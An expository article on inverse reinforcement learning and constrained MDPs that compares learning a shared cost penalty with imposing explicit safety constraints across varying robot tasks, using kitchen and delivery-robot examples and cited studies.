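# Learned cost functions and task constraints for agents whose tasks vary

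## Rewards, costs and constraints when the task changes

A household robot may be asked to make toast, then wash dishes, then clear a table, and it must not break a plate during any of these jobs. The person assigning the jobs rarely mentions plates, because a human helper would not need to be told. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use a kitchen robot of this kind as their example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, and point out that such rules are easy to forget and hard to express mathematically. The robot therefore has to get the rule from something other than the instructions for each job, and its designers have to decide where to store it.

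The designers can learn from human behaviour how bad a broken plate is and add the same cost for it to the score by which the robot compares plans in every job. Alternatively, they can set a condition that a plan has to meet, however much reward the robot loses by meeting it. The choice matters less for a robot with a single job, because the designers can tune the cost until the robot does that job properly. It matters more when jobs differ in how much reward is at stake, because a cost that suits one job may be too weak or too strong for another. Both approaches come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that act to collect a numerical reward.

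### The robot's decision problem

A *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, what its gripper holds and where the plates are. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as lifting a stack. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities of several actions. Following a policy through one job produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

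A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these together. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The *return* of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average, which Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, write as

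$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An optimal policy has the highest return. Some authors, including Kim et al., compute the return over a fixed number of steps, without discounting, which is more natural for a task that ends.

When a kitchen robot is given a new job, its reward function changes but the kitchen stays the same. The *task reward* is the reward that scores one particular job. In an invented example, a robot clearing the table can carry everything in one tall stack, which earns a task reward of 10 because it is quick, but one time in ten a plate falls and breaks. Or it can make two trips with short stacks, which earns 8 and breaks nothing. If the robot is scored only on the task reward, the optimal policy is to carry the tall stack, which breaks a plate about once every ten meals.

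### Learning a reward from behaviour

A robot could learn from watching people carry short stacks. A recorded trajectory of a person doing a job is a *demonstration*, and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers from demonstrations a reward or cost function under which they are optimal or nearly so. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it to MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which also characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

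There are a great many of them. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who attach a reward to each state and collect these rewards in a vector $R$, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the return from each state. The condition is that in no state would the robot do better by taking some other action first and then going back to the policy. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy, because all behaviour then earns the same return, so the zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. A valid $R$ also remains valid if it is multiplied by a positive number or if the same constant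 is added to every state. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or in cents.

They distinguish doubt about units, which remains however much behaviour one observes, from a more ordinary lack of evidence, which new situations can remove. For example, someone who always carries short stacks of plates may be protecting the plates or may have a bad back. Watching that person clear the same table for a year will not settle which, but watching them carry a tall stack of plastic bowls might.

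The ambiguity is often not a problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if the aim is only to find an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough. An earlier paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), works out which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies unchanged in a given task. In both papers, whether the ambiguity is harmless depends on how the reward is used, so ambiguity that is harmless when a reward is optimised on its own may matter when that reward is added to another.

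Real demonstrators are also not perfectly optimal, and the most influential way of allowing for this is the *maximum-entropy model*, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced to predict the routes of taxi drivers. It replaces "the person takes the best trajectory" with a probability for every trajectory $\tau$:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta\, r(\tau)},$$

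where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The parameter $\beta$, which Scobee and Sastry include and Ziebart and colleagues leave implicit, measures how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best option: at $\beta=0$ behaviour is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect optimisation. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. With $\beta=1$, a trajectory worth 10 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as one worth 8. IRL then means choosing the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The formula is exact where actions have certain outcomes; for uncertain outcomes Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, deals with uncertain outcomes properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,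 called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

The model rules out a zero reward, which would make all trajectories equally likely, because people clearly do not act at random. It does not fix the scale of the reward. Halving every reward and doubling $\beta$ gives the same probabilities, so the demonstrations determine only the product of the two. Large values in a learned reward may therefore mean that the demonstrator had a lot at stake, or only that the demonstrator was consistent.

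### Putting a limit on the cost

The alternative is to keep plates out of the reward and count them separately. Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost, here 1 when a plate breaks and 0 otherwise, and let $J_c(\pi)$ be its expected discounted total under a policy, computed just like the return. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an MDP together with one or more such costs and, for each, a *threshold* $\xi$, the largest amount allowed:

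$$\max_\pi\; G_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\xi.$$

A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*. Suppose the owner tolerates one broken plate in twenty meals, so that $\xi=0.05$. Always carrying the tall stack breaks 0.1 plates per meal, so it is not feasible. Always making two trips is feasible and returns 8. The best feasible policy chooses between the two at random with equal probability, for an average of 0.05 broken plates per meal and a return of 9. Lindner and colleagues note that a CMDP, unlike an MDP, may have no optimal policy that avoids randomness.

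Planners usually handle the limit by turning it into a price. The *Lagrangian* form of the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; G_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\xi\big),$$

and $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*, the amount of reward that the robot gives up per unit of cost. At $\lambda=20$ the tall stack is worth $10-20\times0.1=8$, the same as two trips. With any lower price the robot always stacks tall, and with any higher price it never does. At exactly 20 it is indifferent, so the price alone does not pick out the coin toss; for that one still needs the threshold. If guests are waiting and the two options are worth 20 and 16 instead of 10 and 8, the right multiplier is 40. The rule about plates is the same in both cases and the price that enforces it has doubled.

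The procedure that Kim and colleagues describe finds the multiplier iteratively. The planner starts with $\lambda=0$, finds a good policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$, and measures that policy's expected cost. If the cost is above the threshold, the planner raises $\lambda$; if it is below, the planner lowers $\lambda$, but never below zero. Then it plans again. At the end it returns an even mixture of all the policies it found. In the table example, $\lambda$ rises to about 20 and stays near it while the policy switches between the tall stack and two trips. Over a long run, the mixture is close to the coin toss.

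### What "never" can mean

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average, which makes it weaker than what most people would understand by "never break a plate". The literature contains several stronger constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, and the differences that matter most for varying tasks are in what the threshold applies to.

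- **The expected total**, $J_c(\pi)\le\xi$. Bad jobs are acceptable if enough good ones balance them.
- **Every trajectory**, $P\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\big]=1$. Each single job has to stay within the budget, and no run of careful jobs makes up for a careless one.
- **Every time step**, $P\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\big]=1$ for all $t$. No single moment may exceed the limit, though nothing stops small costs from piling up.

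A robot can meet a limit on the cost per step, or on the average cost per trajectory, and still break a limit on the cost of each trajectory. Suppose the cost is the force with which the robot knocks a plate, on a scale from 0 to 1, with no discount. A job with ten knocks of 0.1 meets a per-step limit of 0.2 but breaks a per-trajectory limit of 0.5, because its total cost is 1. If the robot does this in every second job and touches nothing in the others, the expected total is 0.5, which meets a limit of 0.5 on the average.

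The formulations are related. Wachi and colleagues show how to rewrite a per-trajectory limit as a per-step one by tracking the remaining budget. The robot starts the job with a budget of $\xi$, subtracts each cost as it occurs (rescaling for the discount), and at every step may incur no more cost than remains in the budget. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the return for $r-\lambda c$ is the return for $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the expected total cost, which is why the Lagrangian method suits a limit on that total so well. A limit on an expected count also bounds a probability, since the chance of breaking at least one plate is never greater than the expected number of broken plates.

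If costs are never negative, these distinctions disappear at a threshold of zero, because the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in every job and at every step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly calls a constraint *hard* when its threshold equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, and *soft* when the threshold is higher. But Kim and colleagues let costs range from −1 to 1, so a limit of zero on the expected total still allows negative costs at some steps to cancel positive costs at others.

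Scobee and Sastry define a hard constraint without thresholds, as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Imposing the constraint means deleting those actions from the robot's options. They also delete any action certain to lead to a state where no permitted action remains, and repeat this until no such actions are left. The robot then solves an ordinary MDP with fewer choices. This works well when actions have predictable results. In a kitchen where any grip may slip, every policy might carry some risk, and a limit that must hold with certainty could rule out all of them. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict per-step satisfaction impractical in such environments and aims for satisfaction with high probability instead.

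### Two designs

With this vocabulary the candidates from the beginning become two designs.

Design (a) puts the rule into the score. The designers learn one *shared cost* $\hat c$ from human behaviour, and for each task $k$, with task reward $r_k$, the robot solves

$$\max_\pi\; G_{r_k}(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi).$$

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models the human's full reward in any task as $\theta_\star+R$, where $R$ is specific to the task and $\theta_\star$ stays the same whether the person is getting coffee, driving to work or talking to colleagues. $\theta_\star$ covers things like health, money and not breaking the law. In the paper's driving example, $R$ rewards a successful parallel park, and $\theta_\star$ penalises boxing in the neighbouring cars.

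Amin and colleagues show that two candidates for $\theta_\star$ lead to the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant, so rescaling the inferred reward can change behaviour when the task changes. For example, a robot that has no task and is penalised only for broken plates behaves the same whether the penalty is 2 or 200 per plate. If the robot is then told to clear the table, carrying the tall stack is worth 9.8 at a penalty of 2, so it takes the stack in one trip. At a penalty of 200, carrying the stack is worth −10, so the robot makes two trips.

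Design (b) splits the problem between an objective and a constraint, and one can make the split in two opposite ways.

The more common way is to make the shared rules the constraint. Each task keeps its own reward, and the robot maximises $G_{r_k}(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le\xi$, or to one of the stricter limits, with the same $c$ and $\xi$ for every task. Kim and colleagues' kitchen works this way. In Lindner and colleagues' driving version, "turn left", "turn right" and "go straight" have different rewards, but all three share the constraint of keeping a distance from other cars. The designers may write the constraint by hand or infer it from demonstrations. Inferring it is called *inverse constraint learning*.

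The opposite way is to make the task the constraint. The robot has to get the table cleared, and among all the trajectories that clear it, it picks the one with the lowest learned cost:

$$\min_\pi\; J_{\hat c}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{every trajectory completes task } k.$$

The task is now either done or not done, with no reward to trade against plates. The taxi drivers in Ziebart and colleagues' study fit this pattern fairly well, since each trip had its own fixed destination but the same learned road costs applied to every trip.

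The two uses of constraints are easy to confuse because a single planning problem can contain both. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee by the shortest path, subject to constraints on the position and tilt of its hand that keep the coffee in the cup. The tilt constraint is shared across tasks and applies to any cup and any table. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) treats the same kind of problem and also counts a movement's start and required end as constraints. These are known and change with every task, while the shared constraint is unknown and must be learned from the demonstrations.

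## The case for one learned cost function

A shared cost function would save the owner of a kitchen robot a lot of work. People would teach the robot only once how bad a broken plate is, and each new job would then need only its own reward. This depends on the more general claim that a reward learned in one situation carries over to others better than the behaviour it was learned from.

An engineer designing a controller for a machine normally picks a cost and computes the control rule that minimises it. In 1964, Kalman instead started with a given control rule for a linear system and asked whether any quadratic cost would make it optimal. Only some stable rules are optimal for such a cost. Roboticists still call this problem *inverse optimal control*, and they often use the term for the same methods that other researchers call IRL.

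The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy suits only the conditions it was worked out for. Suppose people put the cost of a broken plate at 10. They carry the tall stack because it is worth $10-10\times0.1=9$, while two trips are worth 8. Now someone waxes the floor, and the tall stack loses a plate three times in ten. A robot that copied the policy still carries tall stacks. A robot that learned the cost calculates that the tall stack is now worth only $10-10\times0.3=7$ and makes two trips, though nobody has shown it how to behave on a waxed floor.

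Many reward functions fit the original behaviour, but a second robot needs one that transfers to it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses a heuristic to choose among them, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This does not guarantee that the chosen reward function will transfer.

### Same costs, new destination

Shared costs have had their clearest successes where tasks differ only in where they end. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi routes, with their shared road costs, are the standard example. For a trip from $A$ to $B$, the maximum-entropy model gives a route $\tau$ with total cost $c(\tau)$ the probability

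$$P(\tau\mid A,B)=\frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\text{ from }A\text{ to }B}e^{-c(\tau')}}.$$

The size of the fare does not affect the choice of route. Every route in the comparison arrives, so a reward $b$ for arriving multiplies the numerator and denominator of a route's probability by the same $e^{b}$ and cancels. A fare of 5 and a fare of 500 therefore lead to the same route, and there is no need to compare road costs with fares. A driver may care more about time when a passenger is late for a flight, but then the trips differ in more than their destinations. This is a narrower kind of transfer than Ng and Russell's phrase suggests. Amin and colleagues count the taxi work among methods that imitate behaviour in the environments they are given and do not aim at new tasks.

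Cost maps for ground vehicles have the same structure. *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016) trains a neural network on 25,000 demonstrations by 13 drivers in the centre of Milton Keynes, among bollards, bike racks, slopes and underpasses. The network takes a grid of laser measurements around the vehicle and outputs a cost for each cell. A planner then works out where a vehicle would drive on that map. Training raises the cost of cells that the planner visits more often than the human drivers did, and lowers the cost of cells it visits less often. A planner can use the finished map for any destination on it.

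This procedure has a weakness: it corrects the map only near paths that the drivers or the planner took. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore first trained the network to copy a hand-made cost map, which covers every cell, and then refined it on the demonstrations. They measured each map's error by how far its predicted paths lay from the real ones. The error was 0.286 for the hand-made map, 0.218 for a network trained on demonstrations alone, and 0.182 for the pretrained network. Both networks also clearly beat the hand-made map on a second measure, the probability each map assigned to the drivers' actual paths, but pretraining added little on that measure.

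The unusual cases are more informative than the averages. The hand-made map blocked any cell in which the laser points differed too much in height. This blocked slopes, as well as underpasses, where the scanner hits both floor and ceiling, but it left some stairs passable. After refinement on human driving, the pretrained network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. The designer's rule supplied a cost for places that no driver visited, and the driving data corrected the rule where it was wrong. However, all the learned maps showed additional obstacles from about 13 metres out, the length of the demonstration trajectories. The planner explored that region but the demonstrators never reached it, so training raised its cost.

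### Reaching around another person

An arm's movement is harder to describe than a vehicle's route across a map, because an arm can reach the same cup in countless ways. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson, in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, recorded two people standing side by side at a table and placing coloured balls on pegs, a stand-in for packing chocolates into a box. They modelled a person's torso and right arm with 23 degrees of freedom, the 23 numbers that fix the posture. Their cost function was a weighted sum of features that measured the smoothness of the movement and 16 distances between parts of the two people's bodies. For each recorded reach, the algorithm generated hundreds of slightly different reaches and chose weights that made the recorded reach more probable than the variants.

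To predict a new reach, a planner searched for a low-cost movement from the known starting posture to the known final posture. It planned the rest of the reach as if the partner were still, advanced by a fraction of a second, and replanned using the partner's current position.

The data were seven reaches by one of the two people. Mainprice and colleagues predicted each reach using weights learned from the other six. They measured the mismatch between predicted and real movements with a score that ignores differences in pace. Without replanning, the learned cost scored 31.0. A cost that counted only speed scored 34.1, and one that gave speed and all 16 distances the same weight scored 65.0. The standard deviations over ten planning runs were about 4, so the learned cost's advantage over the speed-only cost is slight. Better support for the learned cost is that it did almost as well on unseen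 reaches as on ones it had learned from. When the planner used weights learned from the reach it was predicting, the score was 28.9, not much better than 31.0.

Replanning made the predictions slightly worse on average, but it helped in the case the researchers designed it for, a reach that the partner's arm seriously obstructed. There the mismatch fell from 52.9 to 44.9, and the movements planned without updates collided with the partner's arm. So a single cost, applied repeatedly as the scene changed, reproduced some of one person's adjustment to another. But Mainprice and colleagues set the obstacle-avoidance weight by hand, and they claim generalisation only to tasks like the demonstrated ones. They thought it would be very difficult to obtain a model for tasks not known in advance.

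In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues wanted the robot to act on the learned cost. They taught robot arms tasks such as carrying a cup of water upright without passing over a laptop. Planners for arms usually start from a rough trajectory and improve it bit by bit, so they can end up with a path on the wrong side of an object without detecting the better one. When the researchers tried to learn a cost directly through such a planner, the learning failed to converge.

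To make the maximum-entropy calculation feasible, they scattered 210,000 arm postures around the straight line from start to goal, linked neighbouring postures into a graph, and replaced each demonstration with the closest path through the graph. They learned the cost function on this graph. The robot then sampled several paths under the learned cost, smoothed each one with a local planner that used the same cost, and kept the one with the lowest cost.

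On new scenes for the laptop task, a standard planner that optimized only for smoothness and obstacle avoidance held the cup 18.2 degrees from upright on average and had the hand above electronics for 17.3% of the trajectory. The figures were 7.4 degrees and 2.1% for the human demonstrators, and 5.3 degrees and 1.2% with the learned cost. The demonstrators did better on collisions, which took up 2.7% of the trajectory against 4.0% with the learned cost. These results are good evidence that one learned function can balance several concerns that nobody knows how to weigh by hand, even when the objects move.

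Each task had its own learned cost, so the result is not evidence that one function can serve several tasks. *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, by Byravan, Montfort and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the system that was also trained separately for each task. That version succeeded in 86 to 96% of unseen scenes when the arm had to approach an object from a given side, but in only 58 to 66% when it had to carry a full can. The researchers suspected that the lower rate arose because the coarse graph represented small tilts of the hand poorly.

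### A known reward plus a hidden one

For tasks that differ in more than their destination, the strongest argument is a theoretical one. In the repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues, the robot knows the reward $R_t$ of each task $t$ but not the shared part $\theta_\star$. The robot proposes a policy $\pi_t$. The human compares it with the best policy $\pi_t^\star$ for $\theta_\star+R_t$, and the robot's loss is

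$$l_t=G_{\theta_\star+R_t}(\pi_t^\star)-G_{\theta_\star+R_t}(\pi_t).$$

Here $G$ is the return, rescaled so that long tasks do not count for more. If the loss is above a tolerance $\epsilon$, the human is surprised and demonstrates the optimal behaviour; otherwise the human says nothing. The robot aims to keep the total number of surprises small, however many tasks it meets.

A robot that can choose the tasks needs few demonstrations to find $\theta_\star$. Suppose breaking a plate has an unknown cost between 0 and 1. The robot sets a task that gives a reward of 0.5 for breaking the plate and watches the human. If the human leaves the plate alone, the cost is at least 0.5, and the next task offers a reward of 0.75. Each task halves the remaining range, and a single task can test every state at once, so the number of demonstrations needed to find $\theta_\star$ to within $\epsilon$ grows only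 as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, regardless of the number of states.

Robots in kitchens do not get to pay people to break plates. The more relevant result lets the tasks arrive in any order, even one that an adversary chose to cause as many surprises as possible. The robot keeps a region of values that $\theta_\star$ might have, and acts as if the centre of the region, $c_t$, were the truth. When it surprises the human, it knows that the demonstrated policy beats its own under $\theta_\star$ but not under $c_t$. Writing $x_t^\star$ and $x_t$ for how often the two policies visit each state, this means

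$$(\theta_\star-c_t)\cdot(x_t^\star-x_t)>\epsilon.$$

So $\theta_\star$ lies on one side of a plane through the centre of the region, and the robot can throw away everything on the other side. It encloses what is left in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller than the old one's by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown values in $\theta_\star$. The region cannot shrink for ever, because no cut ever removes the values very close to $\theta_\star$. The number of surprises is therefore at most

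$$2d(d+1)\,\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

With three unknown values and a tolerance of 0.1, that comes to 101 surprises in the worst case, which would be a lot for a household to put up with. But the figure is the same for a thousand tasks as for a million, and no other result in this section gives a guarantee for tasks that nobody has described yet. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ surprises against an adversary, so some surprises are unavoidable.

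The robot may cause few surprises without having found $\theta_\star$. If the same task comes up every day, the robot can keep copying one demonstration and learn nothing more. The environment can also make part of $\theta_\star$ impossible to learn. If every available plan in a kitchen breaks the same number of plates, no choice of task reward will reveal what a plate is worth. A real person also shows single trajectories, not complete policies. In that case, the human takes over from the state in which the robot erred, and the robot collects a batch of such corrections before it cuts the region. This raises the bound by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

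If $\theta_\star$ and $R$ are right, adding them is also better than obeying a rule. Suppose a pan catches fire and the extinguisher is behind a stack of plates. A robot that may never break a plate looks for another way round, while one that adds the cost of breaking the plates to a large reward for putting out the fire knocks the stack over, as its owner would. On this view, a sensible person treats not breaking plates as a strong preference that a fire can outweigh, rather than as an absolute rule.

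All of this depends on $\theta_\star$ and $R$ being in the same units, as they are in the model. The human acts optimally for exactly $\theta_\star+R_t$, and the robot knows beforehand that every entry of $\theta_\star$ lies between −1 and 1 on the scale of the task rewards. The robot can therefore measure the hidden cost against the known task reward.

But the designer who wrote 10 for clearing a table probably chose the number for convenience. Suppose the owner actually maximises $\theta_\star+\alpha_tR_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is what one of the designer's points is worth to the owner in task $t$. Dividing by $\alpha_t$ gives $\theta_\star/\alpha_t+R_t$, which has the same best policy, so the robot needs $\theta_\star/\alpha_t as its shared cost. If $\alpha_t$ is the same in every task, this is only a change of units, and the guarantees still hold as long as the rescaled values stay within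 a known bound. If $\alpha_t$ varies between tasks, the robot may need a different cost for each task, and if task rewards can be arbitrarily large, no fixed penalty is high enough for all of them.

### Do people have such a cost?

The model also assumes that a stable $\theta_\star$ exists. The most direct tests of this assumption come from pointing at a bar, a much simpler activity than housework. Two papers by the same four researchers use recordings of seated people who reach for a vertical bar from five starting postures, moving only the shoulder and elbow. Both explain the movements by a weighted sum of seven candidate costs, including energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque, and both let the weights change during a reach.

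In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) suggested that a single universal cost function may be unrealistic. They learned cost function weights for each posture from one person's reaches. On those training reaches, the predicted joint angles were off by 10.4 degrees with one fixed set of weights per posture and by 5.6 degrees with eight successive sets. More weights always fit training data better, so the test on a second person, whose movements were not used in training, matters more. There the error fell from 11.5 degrees with fixed weights to 8.2 with eight sets and 7.9 with six. People do seem to change what they minimise between the start and end of a reach, though the test included only one person.

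Five months later the group had moved closer to a universal cost. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 15 people to learn costs at three levels of generality. The baseline was an earlier analysis of the same recordings, in which the cost weights stay fixed during a reach. The errors below are averages over the five postures.

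| Learned cost | Number of costs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One per person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| One per person | 15 | 12.5° |
| One for everybody | 1 | 12.5° |
| Baseline with fixed weights | – | 15.7° |

The paper reports that the single cost for everybody reduced the error by 27% on average. That percentage is based on an overall error of 11.17 degrees, which does not match the paper's results for the five postures. Another table lists 11.17 degrees as the error for one posture under the most specific costs, so it looks like a copying error. Based on the posture results, the reduction is about a fifth, and the single cost beat the baseline in every posture.

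Using one cost function for everybody instead of one per person made practically no difference, but sharing one across all postures added almost three degrees of error. People resemble one another closely in these recordings, and a common cost function handles changes in the situation less well, which is the kind of change that matters for a robot with many jobs. The result is also weaker than a prediction about new people would be, because the training data included reaches by every person from every posture.

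The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The first doubts that the cost stays fixed throughout a movement, and the second proposes a common cost whose weights change on a set schedule during the movement. Both find that joint acceleration matters most, especially as the arm starts and stops. The earlier analysis used the same movements and similar candidate costs but found energy most important. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that when prediction errors are that large, many mixtures of costs fit about equally badly. Researchers have not settled which cost people minimise, even for an arm with two joints.

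A schedule of weights fitted to one reach can't be used to work out the weights for a different activity. The 2025 paper suggests that the nervous system may adjust them to the demands of the task, in which case a robot would need a cost function that takes the task as an input. Neither paper can test this, because everyone recorded was doing the same task. Both calculations treat touching the bar as a constraint rather than a reward, and neither study varied how much a person stood to gain by touching it.

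## Why one fixed penalty fails across tasks

When the kitchen robot's rewards doubled, the penalty needed to enforce its rule about plates also doubled, although the rule stayed the same. A map with three routes shows what happens to a robot whose penalty is fixed.

### Four tasks and one rule

A delivery robot can reach its destination by path A, B or C. Some cells on the map are marked as flower beds, and the rule is that a trip may cross at most one of them. A crosses three, B crosses one and C crosses none, so the rule permits B and C. The designers give the robot a penalty $w$ for each marked cell, the same in every task, instead of this rule, and the robot takes the path with the highest total.

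In task 1 the paths pay 10, 8 and 5. After the penalty they are worth $10-3w$, $8-w$ and $5$. B beats A if $w$ is above 1, and it beats C if $w$ is below 3. More generally, when the paths pay $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, the robot takes B only if

$$\frac{r_A-r_B}{2}\;<\;w\;<\;r_B-r_C.$$

The left side is the robot's gain per extra flower bed from breaking the rule, and the right side is the reward it loses by being stricter than the rule requires. A single penalty can work for several tasks only if it lies between these limits in every one.

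| Task | Pay for A, B, C | Penalties that select B | Choice at $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8, 5 | 1 to 3 | B |
| 2 | 100, 80, 50 | 10 to 30 | A |
| 3 | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | C |
| 4 | 10, 9, 8.9 | none | C |

A penalty of 2 works in task 1. In task 2, path A is worth 94 after penalties and path B is worth 78, so the robot takes A and drives over three flower beds. In task 3, the penalty for the one bed on path B exceeds the reward for the whole trip, so the robot takes path C for a reward of 0.5, although B would have given 0.8 within the rule. No single penalty works in all three tasks, because the ranges of penalties that work in each do not overlap.

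Rescaling the rewards can turn tasks 2 and 3 into task 1, by dividing the rewards in task 2 by ten and multiplying those in task 3 by ten, but it does not help with task 4. In task 4, B beats A only if $w$ is above 0.5 and beats C only if $w$ is below 0.1. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes these limits to 5 and 1, and still no value of $w$ satisfies both. Going from C to B earns an extra 0.1 for one bed, while going from C to A earns an extra 1.1 for three, or about 0.37 per bed. Any fixed penalty per bed low enough to make the robot prefer B to C therefore makes it prefer A to both.

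A robot that has the rule itself discards A and compares B with C. B gives a higher reward in all four tasks, so the robot takes B.

This assumes the owner means the rule as a limit. If the owner instead counts a trampled bed as a loss of 2 points, and a point is worth the same in every task, then A is the right path in task 2, just as breaking the plates was right when the pan was on fire.

### How a learned penalty goes wrong

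A penalty that a robot learns from people can fail in a new task for three reasons. It may be too large or too small relative to the new task's rewards. It may reflect the goals of the demonstrated tasks. Or it may be arbitrary in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

In the flower-bed example, only the size of the penalty is wrong. People who take B in task 1 could have any penalty between 1 and 3 in mind, and a learner can't tell from their behaviour which value would suit a later task. Liu and colleagues give a smaller example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 but passes through a state that the demonstrators avoid, and their detour earns 9. A learner can explain the detour by forbidding the state, or by a penalty of $1+\eta$ for entering it, where $\eta$ is any positive number. If the detour earns only $9-2\eta$ in a new environment, the short path is worth more under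 the penalty, at $9-\eta$, so the agent enters the state, whereas an agent that treats the state as forbidden still takes the detour. A larger $\eta$ protects against larger changes in reward, but a large enough change will always make the agent enter the state.

Demonstrations from more tasks do not yield a correct penalty if no single penalty fits them all. Suppose that people take B in both task 1 and task 2. A learner knows the pay in both tasks and looks for the $w$ that makes these choices most probable under the maximum-entropy model, with $\beta=1$. At the best fit, which is a penalty of about 10, the model matches people's average of one marked cell crossed per trip over the two tasks. But it does so by taking C almost every time in task 1, which crosses no marked cells, and taking A and B about equally often in task 2, which crosses two per trip on average. The robot therefore avoids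 marked cells needlessly in task 1 and breaks the rule on about half its trips in task 2.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) extends Amin and colleagues' point about rescaling to other kinds of change. A learner has to identify the true reward up to a constant to be sure that it will carry over to new transition probabilities and constraints. The paper also shows that safety constraints can make the reward harder to identify from behaviour.

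Penalties have the advantage of needing fewer samples to learn. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare a learner that adds a correction to a known reward with one that infers an explicit constraint. Their bound on the number of samples is larger for the constraint by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the ones the demonstrator took. Those actions must have violated the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken them.

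The penalty offers this saving but transfers less well to new tasks. Yue and colleagues prove that a change in the rewards or transition probabilities can offset a penalty learned as a reward correction and make the agent unsafe. A learned constraint keeps its guarantee in the safety-critical regions that the old and new environments share. The penalty may still be a reasonable choice for a robot that will only do one job.

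A learned cost can also reflect motives specific to the training tasks. Suppose all the demonstrated deliveries went to a house in the north of the map, and the learner has data on the trips but not on the pay. It can fit the trips by assigning a low cost to cells in the north. If the designers then add this cost to the reward for a delivery in the south, it gives the robot an incentive to drive the wrong way, unrelated to flower beds. The same can happen when the learner has data on the pay but the demonstrators also cared about something else, such as getting home before dark.

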